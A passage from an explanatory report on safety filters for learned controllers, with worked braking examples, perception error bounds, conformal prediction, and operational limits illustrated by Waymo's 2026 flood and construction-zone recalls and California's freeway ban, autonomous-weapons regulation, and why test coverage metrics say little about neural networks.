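1. The learned controller proposes an action.
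2. The monitor predicts the state that this action would lead to.
3. The monitor checks whether the backup controller could still recover from that state.
4. If it could, the car carries out the proposal. If not, the backup controller takes over until the car is well inside the safe set again.

With a cycle of 0.1 seconds, the monitor lets the car accelerate when it is 28 metres from the obstacle, because it will still have 26.5 metres left in the next state and will need 19.0 to brake. At 20 metres, accelerating would leave only 18.5 metres, so the backup controller, the only component that needs a proof, brakes fully and stops the car 1.25 metres short of the obstacle.

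**A barrier-function filter** leaves the learned controller running but corrects its actions. In each cycle it calculates h and the resulting limit on u, then finds the smallest change that keeps the proposed action within the limit. With α = 1, the limit is −2.3 m/s² at 28 metres and −5.5 m/s² at 20 metres. The car starts slowing earlier than with Simplex and never brakes as suddenly. With several actuators and obstacles, finding the smallest change is an optimisation problem that the computer has to solve in every cycle.

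**A reachability-based filter** relies on a calculation that starts from failure and works backwards. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, define the backward reachable tube as all the states from which, whatever the controller does, some disturbance can force the system into failure within a given time. To find it, a program computes a value for each state x:

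V(x) = max over controls, min over disturbances, of the smallest margin on the way.

The tube contains every state where V is zero or less. If the margin for the braking car is the distance d, the best control is full braking and the smallest distance the car reaches is d − v²/(2b), so V equals h. The method's advantage is that a computer can find V for systems whose h nobody can derive by hand. The filter doesn't change the policy's actions while V is positive. At the boundary, it applies the control that steers most directly towards higher values of V. In the example, it lets the car accelerate until the obstacle is just under 19 metres away and then brakes fully.

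Some filters instead compute forwards while the system runs. They bound all the states the system could reach in the next few seconds and switch to a backup if any is unsafe.

| | Simplex | Barrier function | Reachability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | The backup controller can recover from every permitted state | h never falls below zero | Failure is avoidable even under the worst stated disturbance |
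| Conservatism | High if the proven recovery region is small | Depends on h and α; often corrects early | Low if V is exact; higher if the program uses loose bounds |
| Computing cost | Mostly before use | An optimisation in every cycle | Grows steeply with the number of state variables |
| Typical failures | Premature or repeated switching | Chattering; no permitted action exists | Late, abrupt corrections; calculation too slow |

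Near the boundary, small fluctuations in the measured state switch the constraint on and off many times a second. This chattering wears out the actuators, according to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026). Simplex designs can avoid it by using different thresholds for giving control to the backup controller and taking it back. Nesti and colleagues did this with an inverted pendulum, a pole that falls over unless a motor keeps correcting it. They calculated an index that is 0 when the pole is balanced and 1 at the edge of the region from which the backup controller can certainly recover. The backup takes over when the index reaches 1 and hands control back only when it drops below 0.1.

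An optimisation is infeasible when no action satisfies all the constraints. Suppose the obstacle ahead requires braking at 5 m/s² or more, while a lorry close behind requires braking at no more than 3 m/s². No acceleration meets both limits, so the filter cannot return an action. A badly chosen h can also make the optimisation infeasible with a single obstacle. If the designer uses h = d, the condition becomes v ≤ αd, which does not contain u. With α = 1, a car travelling at 15 m/s and 10 metres from the obstacle violates this condition whatever acceleration is applied at that instant.

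Reachability calculations become slow as variables are added, because the usual programs work on a grid. For an aircraft with three state variables, Lin and colleagues used 101 values of each, or about a million states, and the calculation took at most two seconds on a graphics processor. For a rover steered by a neural network, they used 100 values of each of three variables and of time, or 100 million points, and bounding the network's outputs on this grid took about 30 minutes. One more variable at the same resolution would make the grid a hundred times larger.

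Cao and colleagues try to avoid sudden interventions by mixing the two actions. Their system carries out (1 − λ) times the learned action plus λ times the safe one, and λ rises from 0 to 1 as the danger grows. They point out that a mixture of two valid actions is itself valid, in the sense that the actuators can carry it out. The mixture can still be unsafe. If the learned controller steers left around a tree and the safe one steers right, the average goes straight into the tree. Jäger and colleagues also object that conflicting commands may cancel out, and conclude that blended controllers are hard to certify.

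### How far ahead to look

Several recent experiments suggest that checking only the next control step is not enough outside a simulator that matches the model.

Jäger and colleagues tested a Simplex design on a wheeled delivery robot that had to stay within one metre of its path. Before the tests, they calculated the states from which each of two simple backup controllers provably returns the robot to the path. This took about 100 minutes per controller on a laptop. During the tests, they injected faults that steered the robot off its path.

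In 4,000 simulated runs using the same equations as the proof, looking one 0.05-second step ahead was enough, and the largest deviation was 0.98 metres. But the equations leave out effects such as wheel slip. On the real robot, deviations reached 11.4 metres with the one-step monitor, and there were 27 violations over 48 interventions. Looking ten steps ahead kept the robot within a metre when it had only one backup controller, but the robot broke the limit three times when it could switch between two. With fifteen steps, it stayed within 0.7 metres in all 70 interventions.

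Those 70 interventions are good evidence for this robot on this ground, but the researchers found the longer horizon by trial and error, and the proof does not cover the effects that made a longer horizon necessary. A neural network that had learned from recordings of a person steering the robot then drove it in three runs on an urban track. With a horizon of twelve steps, the monitor intervened three times and the largest deviation was 0.41 metres. The network mostly drove well, so these runs tested the backup controllers less severely than the injected faults had.

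*Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026) reports a similar result for barrier-function filters. The study replaced one part of its filter at a time to find which part prevented collisions. Vehicles collided when the filter used the standard one-step condition, even when it modelled their shapes exactly. They did not collide when it used approximate shapes with a condition that looks ahead over a backup manoeuvre. This longer condition is meant to ensure that after any permitted action, at least one permitted action remains at the next step.

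A one-step filter can also intervene too often. In *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026), a learned policy kept small drones apart while their satellite positioning was unreliable. The barrier-function filter considered only the current distance and closing speed, so it intervened in harmless encounters that the policy would have resolved, and its corrections disrupted the manoeuvres the policy had learned. The paper's alternative was to give the policy pessimistic position estimates and let it respond. This interferes less, but safety then depends on the learned policy again, and a filter is supposed to remove that dependence.

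Barrier functions have also been tested on a full-sized jet. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes numerous flight tests of VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter, in which a filter called Guardrails enforced limits on g-force, altitude and position inside a geofence. An aircraft measures all of these quantities directly. Avoiding other aircraft would require estimates of their positions, and the paper proposes this as a further step. It mentions ground vehicles only as a possible application.

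### What the guarantee assumes

The system is mathematically guaranteed never to leave the safe set if the model of its motion is correct, the sensors measure the state accurately, the actuators deliver the commanded action, and the system can reach a state that stays safe. The proof does not establish that any of these conditions holds.

The premise about the model fails on the wet road. The designer can assume b = 3 at all times, which is safe on both surfaces but makes the car treat any distance under 45 metres as too short, even on dry days. A robust reachability calculation gives the same answer if the designer treats the grip as a disturbance that may take any value between 3 and 6.

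A less restrictive approach is to prepare several safe sets and use the one that fits the circumstances. Jäger and colleagues' monitor uses only the recovery regions for the curvatures the robot is about to meet, so it permits more actions than it would with a single region valid for every curve. A car could do the same for dry and wet roads, but it would have to detect when a road is wet, and a mistake would bring back the original problem.

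*Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) makes the filter stricter when the driving policy is less confident. In preliminary experiments with small-scale racing cars, this filter matched the lap times of the most permissive fixed filter in familiar conditions and the safety of the strictest one in unfamiliar conditions. The researchers say broader tests are needed to confirm this. The method depends on the policy becoming less confident in conditions it handles poorly, which trained networks do not always do.

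Actuators can also fail. Worn brakes that deliver half their rated force have the same effect as the wet road, so engineers assume a value of b below what new brakes achieve and often add a second brake circuit. The computer can also send a command too late. Nesti and colleagues did not trust the network to be on time, either, so they ran it on one part of a chip and the monitor, backup controller and motor commands on another, with a small supervising program to keep the two parts separate. If the network delivers no fresh command in time, the monitor can switch to the backup.

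Even when everything works, a control cycle can have little time to spare. In the pendulum experiment, sending the state to the network and getting its command back took up to 3.98 milliseconds of a 4-millisecond cycle. Jäger and colleagues' monitor left more time, taking 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst in a 50-millisecond cycle. The worst case was still almost 150 times the average, and they call for a formal analysis of the gap.

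The remaining premise is that a safe state exists and can be reached. The braking example satisfies it easily because a stationary car cannot hit a stationary obstacle. But stopping does not make the car safe from an oncoming car that keeps driving at 15 m/s. The oncoming car covers 37.5 metres during the 2.5 seconds of full braking, and will then hit the stopped car unless one of them steers away. An aircraft cannot use stopping as its safe state either, because it cannot stop in mid-air.

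Designers can improve the backup manoeuvre. For the F-16, the engineers suggest an evasive turn to avoid other aircraft. Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, object that many backup controllers guarantee only that the system will recover eventually, and only from a small region. Their method for linear models looks for the largest region that the system never leaves and sets a deadline for recovery. But no controller can recover from a state where every manoeuvre leads to a collision, so the filter has to keep the car out of such states. This requires assuming limits on what other road users may do, as a model of a city street does for pedestrians.

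### Errors in perception

The distance d comes from sensors, and the basic filter treats it as exact. Engineers can add a margin for small errors. Suppose the measured distance may be up to 2 metres too long and the measured speed up to 0.5 m/s too low. At a measured 15 m/s, the filter has to plan for 15.5 m/s. At that speed, the car travels 7.75 metres during the delay and 20.0 metres while braking on a dry road. With the extra 2 metres, it needs 29.8 metres instead of 26.25. Robust barrier functions build such error bounds into the condition. However, Lin and colleagues point out that for one common type, no valid function may exist if the error bound is too large.

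A margin does not help if the car fails to detect the obstacle at all. For that reason, Nesti and colleagues gave the backup channel of a small rover its own way of detecting obstacles. The learned controller used a camera and a LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses. The monitor and backup controller used only the LiDAR and had no trained components. When somebody threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the backup channel triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds. Two sensors that each miss one obstacle in 1,000 would both miss only one in a million if their misses were independent. They rarely are, because conditions such as heavy fog impair cameras and LiDARs together.

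Lin and colleagues tested how large the assumed error could be before they could no longer prove a taxiing aircraft safe. The aircraft moves at 5 m/s, and a network estimates its position and heading from the images of a wing-mounted camera. It fails if it strays 10 metres from the centreline. They measured the network's errors on simulated images, chose bounds that contained a given share of these errors, and calculated whether the worst errors within the bounds could push the aircraft past this limit. They could prove it safe for 20 seconds with bounds that covered up to 99.68% of the observed errors. At 99.7%, they could no longer prove this with the controller's original settings, but they could with other settings.

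That figure applies to individual estimates, not whole runs. If the network made one independent estimate per second, about 6% of 20-second runs would contain at least one error outside the bounds. Such an error might not push the aircraft off the runway, but the proof would not apply to that run.

For the rover, the same method found starting states from which the worst sequence of perception errors leads to a collision. Lin and colleagues also simulated 10,000 random error sequences from each starting state, which missed many of these dangerous states. The method also estimated the unsafe region more tightly than a standard verification tool, which marked a region 1.9 to 3.2 times as large in a simplified version of the task.

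Conformal prediction is a way to turn a record of past errors into a bound for a new case. Suppose that engineers record, on N test drives, how much the car overestimates its distance from an obstacle that is really 30 metres away. They sort the N errors from smallest to largest. If they accept a probability δ that the bound fails, they use the error at rank

⌈(N + 1)(1 − δ)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 drives and δ = 0.05, this is the 95th smallest error. If it is 2 metres, the filter subtracts 2 metres from the measured distance.

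The argument assumes that the new drive is exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning that every ordering of the 100 drives is equally probable. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so the chance that it is no larger than the 95th smallest recorded error is at least 95%. Under this assumption, the result holds for any network and any distribution of errors.

A bound for a single moment does not cover a whole drive. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) describes a common workaround that divides δ among the moments. If δ is 5% and there are 20 moments, each moment gets 0.25%. The bound would then be the 100th smallest of 99 errors, which doesn't exist. The engineers need at least 399 drives, and with exactly 399 the bound is the largest error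 they recorded. Bounds this wide soon make the predicted set of states too large for the engineers to prove anything.

Geng and colleagues get tighter bounds by accounting for how perception errors depend on the state. For example, camera images may blur at high speed. They divide the states into regions and calculate a separate bound for each, while keeping the stated confidence for the whole run. The resulting sets of reachable states were significantly smaller than with bounds that vary only over time, both on a simulated car that climbs a hill and on a one-tenth-scale racing car.

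Exchangeability is the method's weakest assumption. Errors recorded in summer do not bound errors in snow, and a new camera requires new recordings. The method also needs at least 999,999 recorded drives to give a finite bound with a failure probability of one in a million, even if the bound covers only a single moment of a drive. Conformal bounds are thus better suited to replacing a guessed margin with a measured one than to showing that a car almost never crashes.

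### When nobody has a formula for "unsafe"

Collisions with solid objects are easy to describe with equations for distance and speed. Nobody has such equations for many other dangers, so designers often use a simpler quantity instead. Nesti and colleagues surrounded their rover with three zones. The safety channel limits the speed to 1.5 m/s in the outer zone and 1 m/s in the middle one, and stops the rover in the inner one until a person allows it to continue. They chose the distances by experiment because the wheels slipped on the corridor floor, and checked the forward zones by driving the rover at a wall at close to 3 m/s. They kept the side zones small because the corridor was only two metres wide and larger zones would have stopped the rover constantly. These zones protect the rover from walls and boxes, but a staircase leading down would probably look like free space.

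Designers can also learn the barrier from examples. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) uses recordings labelled as safe or unsafe. One network compresses camera images into a short list of numbers and predicts how actions will change them, and another learns a barrier function over these numbers. The robot's policy, deliberately trained on both safe and unsafe demonstrations, was safe in 41% of its runs without a filter. A filter using the learned barrier kept the robot safe, and its corrections were on average 45% smaller than those of a comparable filter that switches to a fallback.

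Learned filters can also run on modest hardware. The filter in *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026) was trained entirely in simulation and uses only a colour camera. It took 9.2 milliseconds per decision on a wheeled robot's own computer. In 180 real episodes, some with the filter and some without, the filter raised the share of collision-free runs for each navigation policy tested.

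The guarantee can be hard to keep. In *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), a delivery robot's learned barrier value sometimes fell slightly below zero, which put the robot outside its predicted safe set, where no guarantee applied. The robot still avoided collisions because its designers had added a margin around every obstacle. The test used only ten arrangements of obstacles, so it shows that the filter can work but gives little idea of how often it would fail.

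Restoring the guarantee requires a proof that the learned function is a valid barrier. Vertovec and colleagues split this proof into two checks. The first is that no unacceptable state has a value of zero or more, and the second is that every state with such a value has an available control that satisfies the barrier condition. The condition involves the network's rate of change as well as its output, so they extended linear bound propagation, the technique behind the leading network verifiers, to cover both. This let them check larger barrier networks than earlier methods could. But the first check requires a definition of the unacceptable states. The filter that learns from labelled images is meant for cases where nobody has such a definition, so its guarantee can be no more reliable than its labels.

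A mixed approach uses trained networks to describe the scene and ordinary rules to decide what is allowed. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for robots and vehicles that use large pretrained models. The models would produce an explicit list of objects and their relations, and a Simplex-style layer would check actions against it. For the school bus, the filter could treat the point where the car must wait as the obstacle and apply the braking formula unchanged, as long as the list contains a bus with active signals.

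Zheng and colleagues accept that such descriptions will remain incomplete in open surroundings. They therefore want the perception system to output "unknown" when its assumptions fail, so that the filter can slow the car or hand over to the backup controller. The threshold for "unknown" becomes a safety setting like b. If it is too low, the car will keep stopping for shadows and plastic bags. If it is too high, the filter will sometimes let the car drive past a bus that the network has confidently misclassified as a lorry.

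## Limiting where, when and how the system may operate

If a developer knows that a car perceives or drives poorly in certain conditions even with a safety filter, the developer can keep the car out of those conditions.

The number of incidents to expect in a year is the sum, over all conditions c, of

m_c × r_c,

where m_c is the number of miles the fleet drives in that condition and r_c is the number of incidents per mile. Better software and safety filters lower r_c. An operational limit lowers m_c, and it does so even when nobody knows why r_c is high.

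Suppose a fleet drives 2 million miles a year, including 200,000 on freeways, of which 2,000 are in construction zones. It has one incident per 1,000 miles in construction zones and one per million miles elsewhere, so about four a year, two of them in construction zones. Keeping the cars out of the zones would halve the total and reduce mileage by 0.1%. But if the cars fail to recognise half the zones, one of the two incidents remains. Keeping the cars off freeways prevents both, because they can identify freeways from a map alone. This either reduces mileage by 10% or moves those trips to streets with more pedestrians.

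### Who notices that the limit applies

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, proposed rules in 2025 that require a manufacturer to state its operational design domain and certify that its cars are "designed to be incapable" of driving themselves outside it. The Paso Robles Daily News article *DMV approves use of autonomous vehicles for commercial service* describes the domains in the permits of September 2021. Cruise could run its cars in parts of San Francisco between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at up to 30 mph, in conditions no worse than light rain and light fog. Waymo could run its cars on roads with speed limits of up to 65 mph, in rain and light fog.

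A car can check the hour with a clock, but it needs cameras and some judgement to tell light fog from thick fog. Other limits also depend on very different detectors:

| Limit | What it does | Who or what detects that it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Hours and speed | Excludes night or day, or fast roads | The car's clock, map and speed sensors |
| Geofence | Keeps cars inside a mapped area | The car's estimate of its position |
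| Emergency geofence | Clears cars from a fire or police operation | A local official, who notifies the company |
| Weather limit | Stops or reroutes cars in bad conditions | Forecasts, official alerts, company staff and the car's sensors |
| Minimal-risk stop | Ends a trip that the car cannot safely continue | The car's fault monitors and perception |
| Remote assistance | Lets a person answer a question for the car | Usually the car, which has to notice that it is unsure |
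| Staged release | Adds places, cars and conditions gradually | The company and its regulators, from test and incident records |

A minimal-risk stop brings the car to rest in the least dangerous place it can reach. It resembles the backup controllers in the previous section, but it ends the trip instead of correcting one action.

California rewrote its rules in April 2026. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company that receives an emergency geofence has two minutes to direct its cars out of the area and may not send any more in. The rules also set training requirements for remote staff and the stages of release. A company must test light vehicles for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it applies to carry the public commercially. A large operator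 can meet this requirement easily, since Waymo's fleet was covering 50,000 miles in about four hours by autumn 2025.

Companies may expand more slowly than their permits allow. Axios' *Waymo receives approval to operate on San Francisco freeways* (2024) reports that the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which authorises paid rides, had approved Waymo to operate on freeways by early March 2024. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public about 20 months later, in November 2025.

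### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. Claims Journal (2026) reports that the water swept the car into a creek.

Waymo did not yet have software that would make its cars stop. According to its 6 May recall report to NHTSA, it responded on the day of the accident by limiting when and where they could operate. It used weather-related controls and map changes to exclude times and places with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. All 3,791 affected vehicles received this interim remedy the same day, while the company continued developing a final one.

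The San Antonio car had detected the water but responded badly, so Waymo stopped relying on that response and tried to keep its cars away from water. This meant someone had to know beforehand where the water would be, instead of leaving the car to detect it.

A month later, on 20 May, more than two inches of rain fell on Atlanta during the afternoon rush hour, and an empty Waymo car got stuck on a flooded road. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car* reports that this happened before the National Weather Service had issued any flood warning, watch or advisory, and before Waymo's other internal triggers took effect. Waymo suspended service in several cities and reopened in Atlanta after a week. It said only one car there had needed recovery and "a handful" of others were "temporarily waylaid", according to AJC's *Waymo resumes robotaxi service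 in Atlanta after flash flood pause* (2026).

A flood alert is only a proxy for flooding, so it can miss a flood or go out when the roads are passable. Suppose a city's roads flood on ten days a year. Alerts arrive in time on eight of those days, and also go out on 30 days when the roads stay passable. An operator that stops for every alert loses 38 days of service and still has cars out on two flood days. If it stopped whenever heavy rain was possible, it might avoid all ten flood days but lose a hundred days of service. Neither policy covers flooding from a burst water main. AJC's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) reports that Waymo did not answer when a reporter asked how a car would respond to a burst main.

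### Closed freeway lanes

By then Waymo had a second problem of the same kind, and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) includes Waymo's chronology of it. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs into pre-planned construction zones on freeways. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars recognized and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered freeway lanes where construction was under way. The next day Waymo restricted freeway driving again until it could find and address the root causes. On 8 June it decided to recall 3,871 vehicles.

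As with the floods, Waymo first restricted where its cars could operate and then changed the driving software. It began installing the new software on 16 June, started to return cars to freeways on 25 June and finished installing it by 29 June, according to the amended report that NHTSA received on 2 July. The update makes the cars better at recognizing construction zones and slows a car when it detects that it may be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures better and to allow more remote assistance for a car that has entered one.

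According to Waymo, this happened because some cars failed to recognise the construction zone and others prioritised avoiding another freeway hazard. In the second case two requirements conflicted, as in the school-bus recall. A strict rule would not help a car that fails to recognise the zone, and the same is true for school buses.

The 13 entries happened on only three dates. A closure lasts for hours, and cars that run the same software tend to make the same mistake there. If someone notices the first entry promptly, the fleet operator can close that stretch of road to all the other cars within minutes, so one entry need not become seven.

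### What California decided

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, on Interstate 280, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were running a traffic break, in which police hold back all the traffic behind them. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes a video of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it.

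On 11 November the DMV restricted Waymo's permit, prohibiting the company from operating or testing driverless vehicles on any California freeway. In a 17 November statement quoted in CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the department called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety due to recurring incursions" into active construction zones. It noted that the new incidents had come after an earlier restriction and after Waymo's corrective actions. Waymo kept its permit and its service on surface streets. The April rules had explicitly authorized the DMV to impose such partial restrictions, which can limit a company's fleet size, locations, speeds or the weather in which it operates.

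The restriction has no end date and lasts until Waymo shows it has corrected the problems. The DMV wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations. Earlier, in the spring and summer, Waymo's own committees had decided when the cars could return to freeways. Waymo also suspended freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, its other freeway markets. Waymo said it would continue freeway testing with specialists behind the wheel (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

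Waymo replied that the construction-zone encounters on Route 101 had involved no injuries or collisions. An analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that the company's crash rate per million miles was falling. Both points can be true without undermining the DMV's decision. An average over all roads is a poor measure of the risk to people working in construction zones. In the example at the start of this section, the zones are a thousand times as dangerous per mile as other roads, but the fleet's overall rate is only two incidents per million miles because so few of the miles are in the zones.

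The ban covers far more road than the hazard does. A narrower order to stay out of construction zones would have depended on the ability that had just failed for at least the third time that year. Because the fix was in doubt, Waymo could reliably obey only the broad limit.

### When stopping is not safe

When a self-driving car reaches an operational limit, it usually stops somewhere. During a power outage in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's robotaxis halted in traffic and became obstacles. Other drivers can usually get around one stopped car, but a fleet that stops for the same reason can block many streets at once, including for fire engines responding to an emergency.

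On a freeway, even one stopped car is dangerous. A driver at 65 mph (29 metres per second) who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 114 metres to stop. If a bend hides the stopped car until it is 100 metres away, the driver hits it at about 46 km/h. Pulling over can also be a mistake. A passenger caught in the Atlanta flood told AJC that her taxi first got stuck when it tried to pull over for safety into a flooded church car park.

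Remote assistance can get a halted car moving again if a worker is available and makes the right decision. The worker in January's school-bus incident made the wrong one. Availability is hardest to ensure in a citywide emergency. Suppose a power outage knocks out the traffic lights and 400 cars need help at once. If 20 workers each spend 30 seconds per car, helping them all takes ten minutes. Hiring enough workers for that peak would leave most of them idle on a normal day, and the cars could still lose contact with them if the outage also affected the mobile network.

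California's April rules address some of the consequences by requiring companies to report immobilised vehicles and to give emergency crews a way to take manual control and a voice link that staff answer within 30 seconds. This helps crews clear a blocked street, but the car still needs a better option than stopping in the lane. For example, it could finish crossing the junction and park, if its software can do so without working signals.

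### The cost of staying narrow

After Waymo's flood closures, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith called a pause "the responsible and right thing to do" in the short term. But in the long term, he said, a robotaxi service has to function in bad weather because the rest of the world does (Transport Topics, *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*). Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* notes that losing the freeways could also change the cars' routes, the length of rides and their cost compared with Uber or Lyft.

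A company notices these drawbacks every day but doesn't see the accidents that a limit prevents. Developers therefore face steady pressure to widen the domain, and Waymo's domain grew in 2026 despite the recalls. In August, two months after the construction-zone recall, the CPUC approved paid service across 18 counties, according to Engadget's *Waymo receives permission to offer rides in Sacramento and San Diego* (2026). Waymo promised to expand gradually.

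A developer has to widen the domain in which its cars may operate to have a product, and it can do so responsibly. But keeping cars away from a hazard also prevents them from collecting data about it. A fleet that never enters construction zones records no failures there, whether or not it could handle them. The evidence for lifting a limit has to come from simulation, closed tracks or drives with a person at the wheel.

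### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each strike. The person who activates it may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects their users cannot sufficiently predict. For other autonomous weapons, it has proposed limits on the targets, area and duration of use.

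The limits on area and duration work by reducing exposure, as a robotaxi's domain does. Suppose a weapon is meant to attack missile launchers but mistakes one civilian lorry in 1,000 for a launcher, and five lorries an hour pass through each square kilometre. If it searches 4 square kilometres for half an hour, it meets about 10 lorries, and the expected number of mistakes is 0.01. If it searches 100 square kilometres for ten hours with the same recognition software, it meets about 5,000 lorries, and the expected number of mistakes is about five.

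A clock and a position sensor are enough to enforce limits on when and where a weapon operates, although an enemy may jam satellite positioning. Limits on targets are harder to enforce. The laws of war protect soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. In WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026), the ICRC's legal adviser Georgia Haines says that current technology cannot understand contextual signals as a human does. Nobody can define "surrendering" as a condition on pixels. A weapon has one advantage over a car, because holding fire when in doubt usually spares civilians, though it may leave the soldiers who rely on the weapon unprotected.

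Instead of setting fixed limits, US policy requires reviews to ensure that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. The word "appropriate" lets the requirement fit both a missile defence system that has seconds to react and a drone that searches for hours, but no one can check compliance as they could with a boundary or a time limit. The policy may be changing. Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA* reports that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it. In April the Pentagon had revised its separate targeting doctrine, which now envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational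 decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

Opponents of a treaty argue that existing law already covers these weapons. Rachel Bovard of the Conservative Partnership Institute told Fox News' *UN revisits 'killer robot' regulations as concerns about AI-controlled weapons grow* that existing international law should govern if it is sufficient, and warned against subjecting national sovereignty to "international dictates". The US doctrine also contains a more practical argument, that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI may require completely autonomous systems. The robotaxi operator likewise complained that limits reduce usefulness, but the consequences are more serious here, because a country that accepts a limit may lose to one that does not. That risk gives countries a reason to want limits that bind everyone, but also a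 reason to doubt that others will comply.

In October 2026, 163 states voted at the UN for negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, and nine states abstained, according to The New Arab's *Guterres urges legally binding restrictions on 'killer robots' and autonomous weapons*. But the main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus, so a single country can block a proposal. Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025) accuses India, Israel, Russia and the United States of repeatedly doing this.

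At the convention's review conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November, the member states gave a group of government experts two more years to develop an instrument on how the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons. The experts are due to recommend in 2028 whether it should be binding. The ICRC called the lack of a mandate to negotiate binding rules a missed opportunity.

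## What test coverage measures and what it leaves out

A developer who wants to lift an operational limit has to show that it tested the system in the conditions the limit excluded. Developers often summarise their testing as coverage, the share of some defined set that the tests have exercised. A coverage of 95% means little unless the developer names the set, which may be lines of code, neurons in a network or traffic situations on a list. A car can score well on all three and still fail to stop for a school bus.

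### Lines, branches and conditions

Suppose a programmer writes ordinary code that stops the car if a school bus's arm is out or its lights are flashing. The code has one decision, which depends on two conditions.

Statement coverage is the share of program statements that the tests execute. Suppose a program should command a vehicle to stop if a stop arm is out or lights are flashing. One test with both signals on runs the check and the stop command, which gives full statement coverage. Branch coverage is the share of decision outcomes that occur during testing, so full branch coverage also requires a test with both signals off. If the programmer mistakenly typed "and" instead of "or", both tests would still pass, because the correct and faulty versions differ only when exactly one signal is on.

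Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) requires tests showing that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Three tests achieve this: arm only, lights only and neither. The arm-only test exposes the typing mistake, because the faulty program drives on. A decision with ten conditions needs at least 11 such tests, while testing every combination would take 1,024. Aviation's software standard, DO-178C, requires MC/DC for the most critical software.

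Even full MC/DC covers only the code that exists. If nobody wrote code to handle a police officer waving the car on, the missing lines do not lower the score. Avionics engineers therefore also test against the requirements.

These measures provide almost no information about a neural network. An image classifier performs the same multiplications for every picture, so one photograph executes nearly all its code. A single photograph also normally turns some of the network's ReLUs on and others off, so both outcomes occur. The arm policy and the lights policy from the earlier example run identical code with different weights. Any set of tests therefore achieves the same code coverage on both, although only one policy stops for a bus whose lights are washed out.

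### Counting neurons

*DeepXplore* (2017) proposed neuron coverage, the fraction of a neural network's neurons that at least one test activates. A neuron counts as activated if its output exceeds a threshold such as zero. In the paper's example, a picture of a red car activates five of eight neurons, for a coverage of 62.5%.

DeepXplore is based on the idea that random tests seldom combine unusual features. A network that separates faces from cars might mistake a clown's red nose for part of a car, but testers would discover this only if their tests included a clown. To find such cases, DeepXplore starts from an image that several networks classify the same way, then adjusts the pixels until one network disagrees with the others. It also tries to activate neurons that no earlier test had activated. The disagreement suggests an error, so nobody has to label the new images by hand.

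Neuron coverage turned out to be easy to raise. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs activated nearly all the neurons, and reports that odd behaviour still appeared after coverage had reached 100%. The two-neuron network in the section on proofs shows how this can happen. Its output is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), for x between −1 and 1. If the output must never exceed 0.9, the inputs 0.5 and −0.5 both pass, with outputs of 0.5, and together they activate both neurons, so coverage is 100%. But an input of 1 gives an output of 1, which is over the limit.

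Researchers then enlarged the set of items to cover. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes a criterion that divides the range of values each neuron produced in training into k sections and counts the sections that the tests reach. With 300 neurons and 1,000 sections per neuron, there are 300,000 items to cover instead of 300. But the criterion still treats each neuron separately, although the network's output depends on all of them together.

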